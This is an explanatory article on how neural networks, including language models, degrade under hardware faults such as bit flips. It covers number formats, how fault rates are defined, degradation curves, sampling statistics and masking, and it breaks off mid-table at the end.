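# How neural networks degrade as faults spread: the share of corrupted layers, the fault rate, and why damage levels off

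## Faults, layers and the degradation curve

A neural network is a computer model that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Those calculations run on chips, which sometimes produce a wrong number. A fault is any unintended change to a stored or computed value in the network. To find out how many faults a network tolerates, engineers cause them on purpose, which is called fault injection, and plot the network's performance against the amount of damage as a degradation curve.

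### Weights, activations and residual connections

A neural network computes in layers. A basic layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the list of input numbers, W is a table of weights, b is a list of constants called biases, and f is a simple nonlinear function. One common choice of f, called ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Each layer's output y becomes the next layer's input. Training sets the weights and biases, which are then stored in memory and reused for every input. The chip computes the numbers in y, called activations, again for each input.

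A wrong weight affects every calculation until someone reloads the network, while a wrong activation affects only one. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) measured the difference in large language models, which write text one word fragment at a time. Without faults, three models averaged 42.43% correct on a set of programming problems. Flipping one bit in an activation while the model read the prompt lowered the average to 40.18%. Flipping one bit in a weight at the same stage lowered it to 38.23%, because the bad weight kept distorting all the text that followed.

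In a plain chain of layers, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Many modern networks add a residual connection, which carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output, giving y = x + F(x), where F(x) is what the layer computes. If faults silence the layer, so that F(x) is zero, the next layer still receives x. But the residual connection does not help when faults make F(x) enormous, because the sum is then enormous too.

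### Where faults come from

Cosmic rays set off showers of high-energy neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that strikes a chip can flip a stored bit without harming the circuit. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2025) describe such strikes as the typical source of brief hardware faults and are most concerned about self-driving cars. Spacecraft face harsher radiation. Greco, Cena and colleagues (2025) study this setting in *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model*, where they test a network that looks for malfunctions in satellites.

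Low voltage is another cause. A circuit takes longer to settle on its result when the supply voltage drops. If the chip reads the result too early, it gets a wrong value, which engineers call a timing error. In *ReaLM*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a simulated chip design with a normal voltage of 0.9 volts. The bit error rate, meaning the probability that any one bit flips, rose as the voltage fell. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) also lists voltage noise and ageing components as causes. According to *CREATE* (2026), timing errors affect the higher bits of a number most often, because the signals that settle those bits travel furthest.

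Memory can also be defective or wear out. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes two and a half years of error logs from a supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs, the processors that run most large networks. Error-correcting memory, which stores extra check bits, repaired single-bit errors. When two bits failed together, the hardware could detect the error but not repair it, so the GPU tried to replace the faulty row of memory with a spare. One memory error got past these safeguards and persisted for 17 days because no monitoring prompted a reset. The average time between errors was still over 30 times longer for memory than for the rest of the GPU hardware. The logs include only errors the hardware detected, so they can't be used to calculate a rate for silent ones.

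Hardware faults can be transient, disappearing once the chip rewrites or recomputes the value, or permanent, recurring with every use. Xie and colleagues trace permanent faults mostly to manufacturing defects and transient ones mostly to timing errors. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes a common permanent fault in memristive chips, which store weights as electrical resistance. In this fault, called a stuck-at fault, a weight becomes fixed at zero or one. Simulations can fail to distinguish permanent from transient faults, because altering a weight and leaving it altered for the whole test models a permanent defect and an unrepaired transient flip equally well.

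### Why the position of a flipped bit matters

Networks often store their numbers in 32-bit floating point, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign S, eight bits give the exponent E, and 23 bits give the fraction F, also called the mantissa. For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × 1.F

The number 0.5 has S = 0, E = 126 and F = 0. Flipping a single one of its bits has these results:

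| Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Bit 0, the lowest mantissa bit | about 0.50000006 |
| Bit 22, the highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Bit 31, the sign | −0.5 |
| Bit 29, the second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Bit 30, the highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

Bit 30 is dangerous because flipping it from 0 to 1 adds 128 to the exponent, which multiplies the number by 2^128. Every number between −2 and 2 has a 0 in that position, and Greco and colleagues found a 0 there throughout their network. For some values the flip yields infinity or NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result), and such flips caused most of the outright failures in their tests. In a weight of 0.5, flipping bit 29 changes a 1 to a 0 and shrinks the weight almost to zero, but a network can often work without one weight. Li and colleagues found that flips from 0 to 1 in the high exponent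 bits corrupted outputs more often than flips from 1 to 0.

In language models, too, the damage depends on which bit flips. Huang and colleagues flipped one bit at a time in a model running in 16-bit floating point and scored it on yes-or-no questions. It scored 62.79% with the top exponent bit flipped and between 80.46% and 92.89% with any other bit flipped. The model scored 84.00% without faults, below the top of that range, so small differences among the other positions probably mean little. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that during training, too, only exponent flips did measurable harm. The effect of mantissa flips is hard to detect. *GoldenTransformer* (2025) flipped only mantissa bits in ten layers of GPT-2, an early language model, testing one layer at a time. One layer showed a statistically significant effect, which may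 be chance because ten were tested.

The number format limits how much a single bit flip can change a value. The usual 16-bit floating-point format, float16, has five exponent bits, so flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies a small number by 65,536, compared with 2^128 in the 32-bit format. Li and colleagues found that a single fault in an image classifier called NiN reached the output with probability 0.0162 in 32-bit floating point and 0.0028 in 16-bit. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format, so they make up half of its bits instead of a quarter. Huang and colleagues rank quantized integers, which are whole numbers that share a common scale factor, best for recovery from flips, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16.

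Fixed-point numbers have no exponent. The point stays in one place, so each bit has a set value. In a 32-bit format with five bits before the point, the highest of those bits is worth 16. With 21 bits before the point, it is worth 1,048,576. Li and colleagues report a 260 times higher rate of corrupted outputs for a 32-bit format with 21 bits before the point and 10 after it than for one with 5 before and 26 after. Their summary calls both formats floating point, but they appear to be fixed point, since the bit counts match the two 32-bit fixed-point types in their experiments and the arithmetic is consistent with fixed point.

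*BitFlipScope* (2025) uses an 8-bit model on the ground that a single flip causes a larger numerical change when each weight has fewer bits. This can be true even though integers rank high. With only eight bits, no position is low enough to be nearly harmless, so a typical flip changes the weight noticeably, but no flip can push it outside its 256 levels. In floating point, most flips cause tiny changes and a few cause enormous ones.

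### What "10% faults" can mean

Anyone who draws a degradation curve has to decide what "more faults" means. An experimenter can vary:

- the share of corrupted layers, which is the fraction of the network's layers that receive any faults;
- the within-layer fault rate, which is the fraction of values altered inside each corrupted layer;
- the size of each fault, which is how far the altered value moves from the correct one.

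Greco and colleagues have a separate setting for each of the first two. They control the third indirectly, by choosing whether a fault sets the value to zero, applies random noise or flips a particular bit.

In a network with 10 layers of 1,000 weights each, "10% faults" could mean that 100 weights are corrupted in every layer or that all 1,000 are corrupted in only one layer. Either way, 1,000 of the 10,000 weights are corrupted. When layers are equal in size, the corrupted fraction of the whole network is the share of corrupted layers times the fault rate within them, which is 1 × 0.1 in the first case and 0.1 × 1 in the second.

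The damage is quite different, though. In the first test, every layer keeps 900 good weights, and about a tenth of the terms in each sum are wrong. In the second, nine layers work perfectly, but the tenth may output numbers unrelated to the input. Without a residual connection, every later layer then has only that output to work from. Corrupting 20% of the weights in half the layers would also affect 1,000 weights, but the result would be different again.

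Real layers differ in size, so 10% of the layers may hold much more or much less than 10% of the weights. The definition of a layer also varies between studies. Huang and colleagues count a whole Transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model, as one layer, although it contains several tables of weights. By that count, the smallest of their three main models has 32 layers.

Rates per bit and rates per value are also easy to confuse. If each bit of a 32-bit number flips independently with probability p, the number changes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^32. A bit error rate of 0.1% therefore alters about 3% of the values, and a rate of 1% alters about 27%.

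Fault size and fault rate also can't substitute for each other. Xie and colleagues kept the total error in a calculation constant and varied its makeup from a few large errors to many small ones. Some parts of a language model tolerated either a few large errors or many small ones, but failed with a moderate number of medium-sized errors. Other parts tolerated only many small errors. A degradation curve that varies one of the three quantities therefore describes the network only at the values the experimenter chose for the other two.

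### The shape of the curve

Most descriptions of a degradation curve include the same parts, from left to right. The curve starts flat, because the few faults present make no measurable difference. The onset is the fault rate at which performance first drops measurably below its fault-free level, and performance continues to fall from there. In many experiments the fall ends in a plateau, where further faults cause little or no further measured loss, either because the network has no function left to lose or because part of its function survives.

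When Greco and colleagues corrupted all layers and raised the fault rate within them, the network began to degrade at a rate of about 0.8%. The curve levelled off at around 30% when faults set values to zero, and at around 10% when faults were random noise. On a linear axis from 0 to 100%, an onset at 0.8% sits almost on the left edge, so a reader could easily conclude that the network had no tolerance for faults. In some tests that altered layer outputs but not weights, the same network did degrade linearly, with no flat start.

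### What the vertical axis measures

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the simplest measure. Its practical floor is the chance level, the score of a system whose output ignores the input. On a balanced test with two options, that is 50%. Huang and colleagues injected computation faults just as their models produced the first word of an answer. On yes-or-no questions in English, average accuracy fell from 83.71% to 79.47%. On a two-option test in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole, it fell from 55.72% to 54.37%. The models were close to chance on the second test before any fault and had little accuracy to lose, so the smaller drop does not show that they resisted faults better there.

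The problem remains even when researchers divide by the starting accuracy, as some do. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) uses the relative accuracy drop, which is 1 minus the ratio of faulty to fault-free accuracy. If guessing scores 50% on both of those tests, a model reduced to guessing would show a relative drop of 40% on the first and only 10% on the second.

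The silent data corruption (SDC) rate is the fraction of outputs that faults turn wrong without any crash or warning, so its curve rises as the network gets worse. Greco and colleagues take only the samples that the network classified correctly without faults and count how many it now gets wrong. Li and colleagues' SDC-1 counts any case in which the top answer differs from that of the fault-free run, so it includes faults that turn a wrong answer into a right one, which Greco and colleagues' measure excludes. Li and colleagues also use a stricter measure, SDC-5, which requires the new top answer to fall outside the original top five.

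Loss measures how little probability a model gave to the correct answer. For language models, it is usually the average negative logarithm of the probability given to each correct next word fragment. Perplexity is the exponential of that average. In the training study *Exploring Silent Data Corruption*, the small model had a loss of 4.30 without faults, which is a perplexity of about 74. This means the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 74 options. That loss varied by only 0.006 across ten random starts, so even a slight rise would stand out.

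Loss and perplexity have no upper limit comparable to the chance level for accuracy. A model that is confidently wrong can score far worse than one that guesses evenly, and its perplexity may keep rising after its accuracy has fallen to chance. When faults are few, loss responds to any change in the probabilities, while accuracy changes only when a top answer does, so the same faults can raise a network's loss before they lower its accuracy.

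## How a curve is measured and what can distort it

Each point on a degradation curve is an average over many trials. In each trial, the experimenter corrupts the network at random, scores it and then repairs it. Several choices in this procedure can raise, lower or bend the curve for the same network.

### One campaign, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to know how well a ten-layer image classifier works when 20% of its layers each have 1% of their weights corrupted. The engineer would:

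1. Score the undamaged network on a set of test images.
2. Choose two of the ten layers at random.
3. Choose 1% of the weights in each of those layers at random and flip a random bit in each weight.
4. Score the damaged network on the same images.
5. Restore the original weights.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with new random choices and average the scores.
7. Move to the next setting, such as 40% of the layers, and repeat from step 2.

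The random choices come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and reusing the seed gives the same choices. Greco and colleagues ran ten experiments with each of three seeds, restored the network after each experiment and averaged all 30 results. If the network isn't restored and each trial corrupts a random 1% of a layer's weights, about 9.6% of the weights are wrong by the tenth trial, but the engineer still plots the result at 1%.

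The fault-free score should come from the network in the number format it will use on the chip. Many chips round weights to fewer bits, which can reduce accuracy before any fault occurs. In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) scored each network in floating point, then converted it to the shortest fixed-point format that lost no accuracy and scored it again. The format also shifts the curve. One of their networks tolerated ten times as many bit errors in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one. In *MRFI*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn that many earlier tools left the format unstated, which biased their results.

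Each trial tests one pattern of damage, however many images it uses, because the corrupted weights stay the same for every image in the trial. A campaign with 10,000 images and five trials therefore tests only five patterns. More images make the score for each pattern more precise, but measuring how much the patterns differ takes more trials.

Rounding can distort the curve at low fault rates. A rate of 0.09% in a layer of 1,000 weights comes to 0.9 faults. A program that rounds down injects no faults at 0.09% and one fault in every trial at 0.1%, so the curve jumps. Huang, Liu and colleagues avoid this by drawing the number of faults in each trial from a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen. With an average of 0.9, about 41% of trials get no fault, 37% get one and the rest get two or more.

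### Why every trial needs a new choice of layers

When the horizontal axis is the share of corrupted layers, the result depends on which layers the experimenter picks. Suppose a ten-layer network has 90% accuracy and one critical layer, meaning a layer whose corruption alone ruins the output. Corrupting that layer lowers accuracy to 10%, while corrupting the other nine has no effect.

When a network has one critical layer, the position of the drop in accuracy reflects only the order in which the experimenter corrupts the layers. If the experimenter always corrupts a ten-layer network from front to back and the critical layer is third, accuracy stays at 90% for the first two layers and drops to 10% at the third. If the critical layer is ninth, the curve stays flat until 90% of the layers are corrupt. The second network looks more robust than the first, although each has exactly one weak layer.

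Choosing a new random set of corrupted layers for every trial removes this effect. With k corrupted layers, the set includes the critical layer in k out of 10 trials on average, so the mean accuracy is 90 − 8k percent. Wherever the critical layer sits, mean accuracy falls in a straight line from 82% with one corrupted layer to 50% with five and 10% with all ten.

Some experimenters may prefer nested sets, in which the layers corrupted at 20% stay corrupted at 30% and one more is added. The change between neighbouring points in a trial then shows what the added layer did. Using a single order for the whole campaign brings back the original problem, but a new random order for each trial gives the correct average, because every layer is equally likely to be in the set at every share. Neighbouring points still have most of their corrupted layers in common, so a lucky draw at 20% also raises the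 score at 30%, and the curve can look smoother than the evidence warrants.

Nested faults also occur in real hardware. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) describes low-voltage memory in which a bit that fails at one voltage is likely to fail at lower voltages too, and the pattern of failures differs from chip to chip. An experimenter would imitate this by drawing a new fault pattern for each simulated chip and keeping its existing faults as the voltage falls and new ones appear.

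Choosing the corrupted layers at random adds the most scatter in the middle of the curve. Ten layers contain 45 different pairs and 252 different sets of five, but only one set of ten, so this scatter disappears when every layer is corrupted. In the imaginary network, trials with five corrupted layers score 90% or 10% equally often, so an average over 30 trials has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A bump halfway along a share-of-layers curve may therefore be due to chance alone.

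### What an average can hide

Reagen and colleagues built Ares, a tool that flips random bits in a network's weights, its activations or, in a recurrent network, the hidden state that carries memory from one time step to the next. The user sets the bit error rate, and every bit in the chosen part is equally likely to flip. Ares injects weight faults before the network runs, which adds no running time. It injects faults in activations and hidden states during the run, which slowed the run by a factor of less than 3.5. The researchers used Ares to measure how sharply six networks failed and how much their layers differed in fault tolerance.

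They also compared the simulation with a fabricated chip running a three-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits. They lowered the voltage of the memory holding the weights, used counters on the chip to record the number of wrong bits, and then simulated random flips at the same average rates. The simulated and measured classification errors differed by 12% on average. This is good support for simulating memory faults in the weights of a small network, but the test did not cover faults in activations or in the arithmetic circuits.

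A result from Ares shows how an average can mislead. LeNetCNN, another small digit recognizer, misclassified 0.9% of its test images without faults. In 100 trials at a bit error rate of 0.1%, the mean error was 12.2% but the median was only 6.8%, so half of the trials had errors of at most 6.8% and the other half must have averaged at least 17.6%. Reagen and colleagues attribute the gap to unusual fault patterns that affected some digits more than others. Sometimes the network kept misclassifying one digit, and sometimes it got about half of the digits wrong, which raised the total error more.

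Those figures show a lopsided spread, not two separate groups. But a smooth average can also come from trials that all either survive or collapse. Suppose a network scores 90% until a fault hits a fatal spot, after which it scores 10%, and each random fault has a 0.1% chance of hitting such a spot. The chance of surviving n faults is 0.999^n, which gives these results:

| Faults per trial | Trials that survive | Mean accuracy | Median accuracy |
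|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 89.2% | 90% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 82.4% | 90% |
| 500 | 60.6% | 58.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 39.4% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 5.0% | 14.0% | 10% |

Averaging across trials can make a sudden collapse look as if the network loses a little accuracy with each fault. At 500 faults, every trial scores either 90% or 10%, but the mean is 58.5%. The median also hides this split, because it switches abruptly from 90% to 10% and leaves out the minority of trials at the other score. Plotting the individual trials, or the share that fall below a stated score, would show the collapse.

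Real language models can come close to this pattern. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) injected random bit flips into the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a bit error rate of 0.03%, and repeated the test with 500 seeds. Most trials stayed near the normal perplexity, but 26 (5.2%) went above 100, which the researchers counted as catastrophic failure. The worst trial reached 6,442, which alone adds almost 13 to the mean of all 500.

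Liu and Chen then searched the faults in representative failed trials and found single bit flips that could cause the collapse alone. The flips they traced all affected weights that multiply the same activation channel (one position in the layer's list of input numbers). That channel reached a magnitude of about 6, while most of its neighbours stayed between −0.2 and 0.2, so an error in one of those weights had an unusually large effect on the layer's output. These trials collapsed because of where a fault landed, which the bit error rate on the horizontal axis does not show.

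### How many trials are enough

A small campaign can miss rare collapses. If 5.2% of trials collapse, there is a 59% chance of seeing no collapses in ten trials and a 20% chance of seeing none in 30. Even with Liu and Chen's 500 trials, the 5.2% figure has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points. A curve for random faults also can't show the most harm that deliberately chosen faults could do, however many trials are run. Liu and Chen cite an attack that ruined an 8-billion-parameter language model by flipping only three bits.

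For single faults, engineers can calculate the sample size in advance. This method, called statistical fault injection, treats every possible fault as a member of a population and tests a random sample, much as a pollster interviews some of the voters. The formula is

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (t² p(1 − p)))

where n is the number of faults to inject, N is the number of possible faults, e is the acceptable margin of error, t depends on the desired confidence, and p is the expected fraction of faults that cause a failure. Setting p to 0.5 is the cautious choice, because it gives the largest sample.

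In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on two image classifiers, using faults that fix one bit of one weight at 0 or 1. ResNet-20 has 268,346 weights of 32 bits each, so it has 17,174,144 possible faults. MobileNetV2 has 141,029,376 possible faults. For a margin of 1% at 99% confidence, the formula gives 16,625 injections for ResNet-20 and 16,639 for MobileNetV2, a difference of only 14 even though MobileNetV2 has about eight times as many possible faults.

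Such a sample can estimate how often a random fault harms the whole network, but it can't rank the layers. Only 27 of the 16,625 injections fall in ResNet-20's first layer, so the outcome of each one changes that layer's estimated failure rate by almost 4 percentage points. The formula also assumes that every fault in the population is equally likely to cause a failure, which is false when the population mixes layers and bit positions.

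Ruospo and colleagues therefore applied the formula separately to each bit position in each layer. With p at 0.5 everywhere, ResNet-20 needed almost 4.9 million injections, or 28% of all possible faults. They then estimated p from the weights instead. Where flipping a bit barely changes a typical weight, a failure is unlikely, so p is small and a smaller sample is enough. This reduced the injections to 1.21% of the possible faults in ResNet-20 and 0.55% in MobileNetV2.

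To check the results, they injected every possible fault and ran all 10,000 test images each time, which took about 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 for MobileNetV2. The samples came close to the full results, with average margins of error of 0.08% and 0.008%. This check matters because the estimate of p rests on the assumption that a larger change in a weight is more likely to cause a wrong answer.

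Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, reduced the number of injections further by also grouping values by size, since flipping the same bit can be harmless in one number and disastrous in another. They put more injections into groups that are common and hard to predict, then weighted each group's result by how often its values occur. For activations in ResNet8, a small image classifier, the method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, while an earlier method that did not group values this way needed 740,354 injections and over seven hours. Its estimates stayed within 1 percentage point of the results of an exhaustive campaign. The largest reduction, 72.1 times fewer injections, was on a bigger model, where the researchers could not check the estimates against an exhaustive campaign.

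All of these sample sizes are for trials that estimate the chance that a single random fault changes an answer. When each trial on a curve has hundreds of faults at once, the faults can combine or cancel, and the trial samples only one of an astronomical number of possible patterns. To estimate the share of patterns that cause a collapse, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, an engineer needs up to about 385 trials at each fault rate.

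### Equal fault rates and equal fault counts

How parts of a network compare depends on whether they receive the same fault rate or the same number of faults. At a rate of 0.1%, a layer with 1,000 weights gets one fault and a layer with 100,000 gets 100. Giving each layer ten faults instead corrupts 1% of the small layer and 0.01% of the large one. Either choice can make one of the layers look weaker.

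*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) plots whole-network accuracy against both quantities but compares the network's modules by rate alone, because the modules hold different numbers of bits. Modules with 32-bit data were more sensitive than those with 8-bit data. Part of this difference may come from comparing them by rate, since a 32-bit number has four times as many bits that can flip.

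In *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger*, Sotiropoulos, Neu and colleagues (2026) studied a chip design for Belle II, a particle physics experiment in Japan that uses a neural network to help decide in real time which collision data to keep. In simulation, they flipped bits in the design's 211,245 signals, which are internal connections that carry data. They counted a run as failed if the system stalled, timed out or produced output packets that the next system could not read, but they did not measure lost accuracy.

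In the proportional-rate campaign run by Sotiropoulos and colleagues, every signal was equally likely to suffer a fault. The postprocessing stage has only 6,010 signals, so it received about four faults per run, and 52.93% of its runs passed. In their fixed-rate campaign, each part received faults as often as the full design did. The postprocessing stage then received about 77 faults per run, and only 0.03% of its runs passed. The researchers conclude that the stage did well in the proportional-rate campaign only because it received so few faults.

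Equal counts also bias the comparison, because they give smaller parts a higher fault rate. Those 77 faults equal 1.3% of the number of signals in the postprocessing stage, while the neural network block received about 54 faults per run, equal to only 0.05% of its 116,158 signals. Equal rates better predict which part will cause the most failures under uniform radiation, because a small part is hit less often. Equal counts are better for comparing the harm from a typical fault in each part. Both campaigns led to the same advice, which was to protect the preprocessing stage and the neural network block first.

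Where failures were detected also affected the results. The full design's mean time to failure was 110.4 microseconds when measured by the system's existing checks, which sat mainly at its output, and 44.1 microseconds when measured by monitors between the stages, which caught stalls sooner. In a run with many faults, more of them arrive before a late check detects the failure, so the design seems to survive more damage than it does.

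### Software faults and hardware faults

Most of the campaigns above change weights or activations directly in software, an approach called application-level or algorithm-level injection. But real faults begin in a circuit, and one bad circuit can corrupt many values or crash the program. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) distinguishes two more detailed levels. Microarchitecture-level tools simulate the inside of the processor, and instruction-level tools alter the results of individual machine instructions. Both can reflect how a GPU behaves. Algorithm-level injection cannot, but it runs fast. Greco and colleagues add that software bit flips may be accurate for main memory but are less realistic for computing cores and control logic.

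The level at which faults are injected can change which protection looks best. In *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024) tested three methods that protect image classifiers by limiting or adjusting their activations. They first flipped bits in the weights at application level. Then, at instruction level, they simulated permanent faults in a GPU's arithmetic units and in its registers, which hold numbers during a calculation. The three methods ranked differently at the two levels. Application-level injection caused no crashes or hangs, but at instruction level these made up to 47.5% of outcomes for register faults in one network.

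The two campaigns corrupted different things, so some of the disagreement may come from where the faults struck and how long they lasted. But the results still differed when the researchers matched the bit error rates. The more detailed tests took about 96 hours, while the application-level tests took 3 hours on a larger set of machines, which helps explain why the simpler method is so common.

Huang, Liu and colleagues compared their software tool with a detailed accelerator simulator on the image classifier VGG-16, and accuracy fell in a similar way in both as the number of bit flips increased. This result and the chip test of Ares suggest that software injection can reproduce the general shape of a curve, at least for flips in stored values. Software injection is a weaker basis for choosing between protection methods or predicting crashes.

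*ENFOR-SA* (2026) presents a hybrid method that simulates the circuit only for the data where a fault occurs and runs the rest of the network in ordinary software. The method took only 6% longer on average than injecting faults purely in software and ran 569 times faster than a circuit-level simulation of the full chip.

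## Why performance holds at low fault rates and then drops

Most random faults never change a network's answer. In the studies of single transient faults that Li and colleagues compiled, mostly on image classifiers, only about 0.1% to 1.6% of faults did. The effects of the rest disappeared before reaching the final answer, which is called masking. Performance holds while masking removes nearly every fault, and it drops once unmasked faults become common.

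### How a wrong number disappears

Masking starts inside each number, because many of its bits barely affect its value. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*, measured this in 16 networks, including language models, image generators and image classifiers. They flipped one bit position at a time in every value of an intermediate result and scored the network after each change. In float16, every network stayed within its quality limit when they flipped any one of the lowest six of the ten mantissa bits. For language models, that limit was a 1% rise in perplexity. The equivalent figures were four of seven mantissa bits in bfloat16 and 15 of 23 in 32-bit floating point. These figures come from the image generators, which were the least tolerant. Text-generating language models tolerated a flip in any one of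 the lowest nine or ten bits in float16.

Damage can jump suddenly as flips move to higher exponent bits. Mubarik and colleagues flipped bits in 1% of the targeted float16 values in Llama-3 8B, a language model with a normal perplexity of 6.64. Flipping the lowest exponent bit, which doubles or halves a value, raised perplexity to 6.81. Perplexity rose to 7.01 with the next bit, which changes a value by a factor of 4, and to 98.6 with the one after that, which changes a value by a factor of 16. *LM-Fix* (2025), which presents a way to detect flipped bits in stored language models, indirectly supports the finding that flips in low bits do little damage. The few flips its detector missed were mostly in the lowest bits and left perplexity essentially unchanged.

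A layer adds many products together, so an error that noticeably changes one value may barely change the total. If a layer adds 1,000 products that are each about 1 or −1, the total is typically about 32 in size. A single mantissa flip changes a weight by at most half its own size, so it moves the total by at most 0.5, or less than 2% of its typical size. However, an exponent flip can make one product larger than the other 999 combined, and adding the other terms then does little to dilute the error.

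ReLU removes some of the remaining errors. If the correct sum is −3 and a fault changes it to −1, ReLU outputs zero in both cases. If the fault changes the sum to 5, ReLU outputs 5 instead of zero. ReLU's output has no upper limit unless designers add one.

Many image classifiers also have pooling layers, which combine neighbouring activations into one. Max pooling keeps only the largest. Given 5, 3, 2 and 0, it outputs 5, and it still outputs 5 if a fault turns the 3 into a 4. If the fault turns the 3 into a million, max pooling outputs a million. Average pooling over the same four values passes on a quarter of any error.

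Normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, can help or hurt. Li and colleagues observed that it pulled faulty values back towards normal in two older image classifiers. In language models, a very large error can instead make normalization shrink all the other values almost to zero. For example, if 4,096 activations are each about 1 in size and a fault turns one of them into a million, a common form of normalization divides them all by their root mean square, which is now about 15,600. The faulty value comes out as 64, but the others shrink to about 0.00006, so the information they carried is almost gone. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, suggest that normalization, residual connections and attention (the step that mixes information between words) together explain why language models are so fragile, though they did not test the three separately.

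The output decision is the last point at which a fault can be masked. A classifier that scores "cat" at 8.1 and "dog" at 6.4 still answers "cat" if faults change the scores to 7.3 and 6.9, because "cat" still scores highest. Huang and colleagues made their language models always output the word fragment with the highest score, so a fault changed the output only if it changed which fragment scored highest. Many chat systems instead pick the next fragment at random according to its probability, so even a small change in the scores can occasionally alter the text.

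A large error is much harder to mask. Li and colleagues report that in tests on the image classifier AlexNet, more than 80% of the faults that moved an activation far from its correct value changed the answer.

### The chance of hitting a critical bit

The simplest model of a degradation curve divides bits into two kinds. A critical bit ruins the output if it flips, and masking hides a flip in any other bit. Let n be the number of bits at risk, c the fraction that are critical and p the bit error rate. If bits flip independently, the chance that no critical bit flips is

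(1 − p)^(nc) ≈ e^(−ncp)

The product ncp is the average number of critical hits per trial. The model gives the following failure rates for a network with a million critical bits (nc = 1,000,000). The last two columns give the rates if the network fails only after two or ten hits.

| Bit error rate | Average critical hits | Trials that fail: one hit is enough | Two hits needed | Ten hits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
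| 10^−9 | 0.001 | 0.1% | under 0.001% | almost none |
| 10^−8 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.005% | almost none |
| 10^−7 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.5% | almost none |
| 10^−6 | 1 | 63% | 26% | almost none |
| 3 × 10^−6 | 3 | 95% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 10^−5 | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 54% |

The one-hit model has no threshold, because every added fault has some chance of ruining the network, however low the fault rate. The curve seems to have one because bit error rates span many orders of magnitude, so engineers usually plot them on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the rate by ten. On that axis, the curve looks flat up to about 10^−8 and then seems to drop sharply.

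On a linear axis, the one-hit curve has no flat start and is steepest at zero. Raising the bit error rate from 0 to 10^−8 increases the share of trials that fail by 1 percentage point. The same increase starting from 10^−6 adds only about 0.4 points, because most trials have already failed. The curve looks flat at first on a logarithmic axis because each step to the left cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, and after a few steps it is too small to see.

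In this model, the onset therefore depends on the precision of the experiment. An engineer who can detect a 1% loss would place the onset at a fault rate of 10^−8, while one who runs enough trials to detect a 0.1% loss would place it at 10^−9 for the same network.

### When one fault is not enough

If a network fails only after two critical hits, the fraction of failed trials becomes

1 − e^(−ncp)(1 + ncp)

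At low rates this is about (ncp)²/2, so cutting the bit error rate by a factor of ten cuts failures by a factor of 100. The curve starts out level even on a linear axis, so the shoulder is real. If failure requires ten hits, the shoulder is longer and the drop is sharper. An engineer can tell the cases apart by comparing the losses at two low rates a factor of ten apart. A tenfold difference in loss suggests that single hits cause the failures, and a hundredfold difference suggests that pairs do.

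Error-correcting memory follows the two-hit pattern because it loses data only when two bits in the same block flip. Mubarik and colleagues note that the frequency of such pairs grows with the square of the bit error rate.

Performance can also hold at first and then drop because errors too small to change the result individually add up. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 point and each fault randomly raises or lowers that lead by 0.01. The shifts partly cancel, so their typical sum grows only with the square root of the number of faults. This sum is 0.1 after 100 faults, 0.32 after 1,000 and 1 after 10,000. The chance that the correct class loses its lead is negligible at 100 faults, about 0.08% at 1,000 and 16% at 10,000.

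Plotting perplexity instead of loss can make the drop in performance look more sudden. In one test, Mubarik and colleagues fixed the lowest exponent bit of some float16 values at 1, which doubles any value that should have a 0 there. Perplexity rose by a factor of 1.05 when they did this to 0.1% of the values and by a factor of 30 when they did it to 5%. The number of faults grew 50-fold, but the increase in perplexity grew 580-fold. Since perplexity is the exponential of loss, those factors correspond to increases in loss of about 0.05 and 3.4, a 70-fold difference that is much closer to the growth in faults.

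### Thresholds in six older networks

In 2018, Reagen and colleagues flipped random bits across all the weights of five image classifiers and a network that recognizes spoken digits, and measured how each network's classification errors changed with the bit error rate. All six networks stored their weights in the same 16-bit fixed-point format, with three bits before the point and 13 after it. The highest bit error rate that caused no increase in classification errors ranged from 4 × 10^−9 in VGG16 to 6 × 10^−6 in LeNetCNN, which is 1,500 times higher.

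Most of that spread comes from the size of the networks, as converting the rates into numbers of flipped bits shows:

| | VGG16 | LeNetCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 135 million | 0.6 million |
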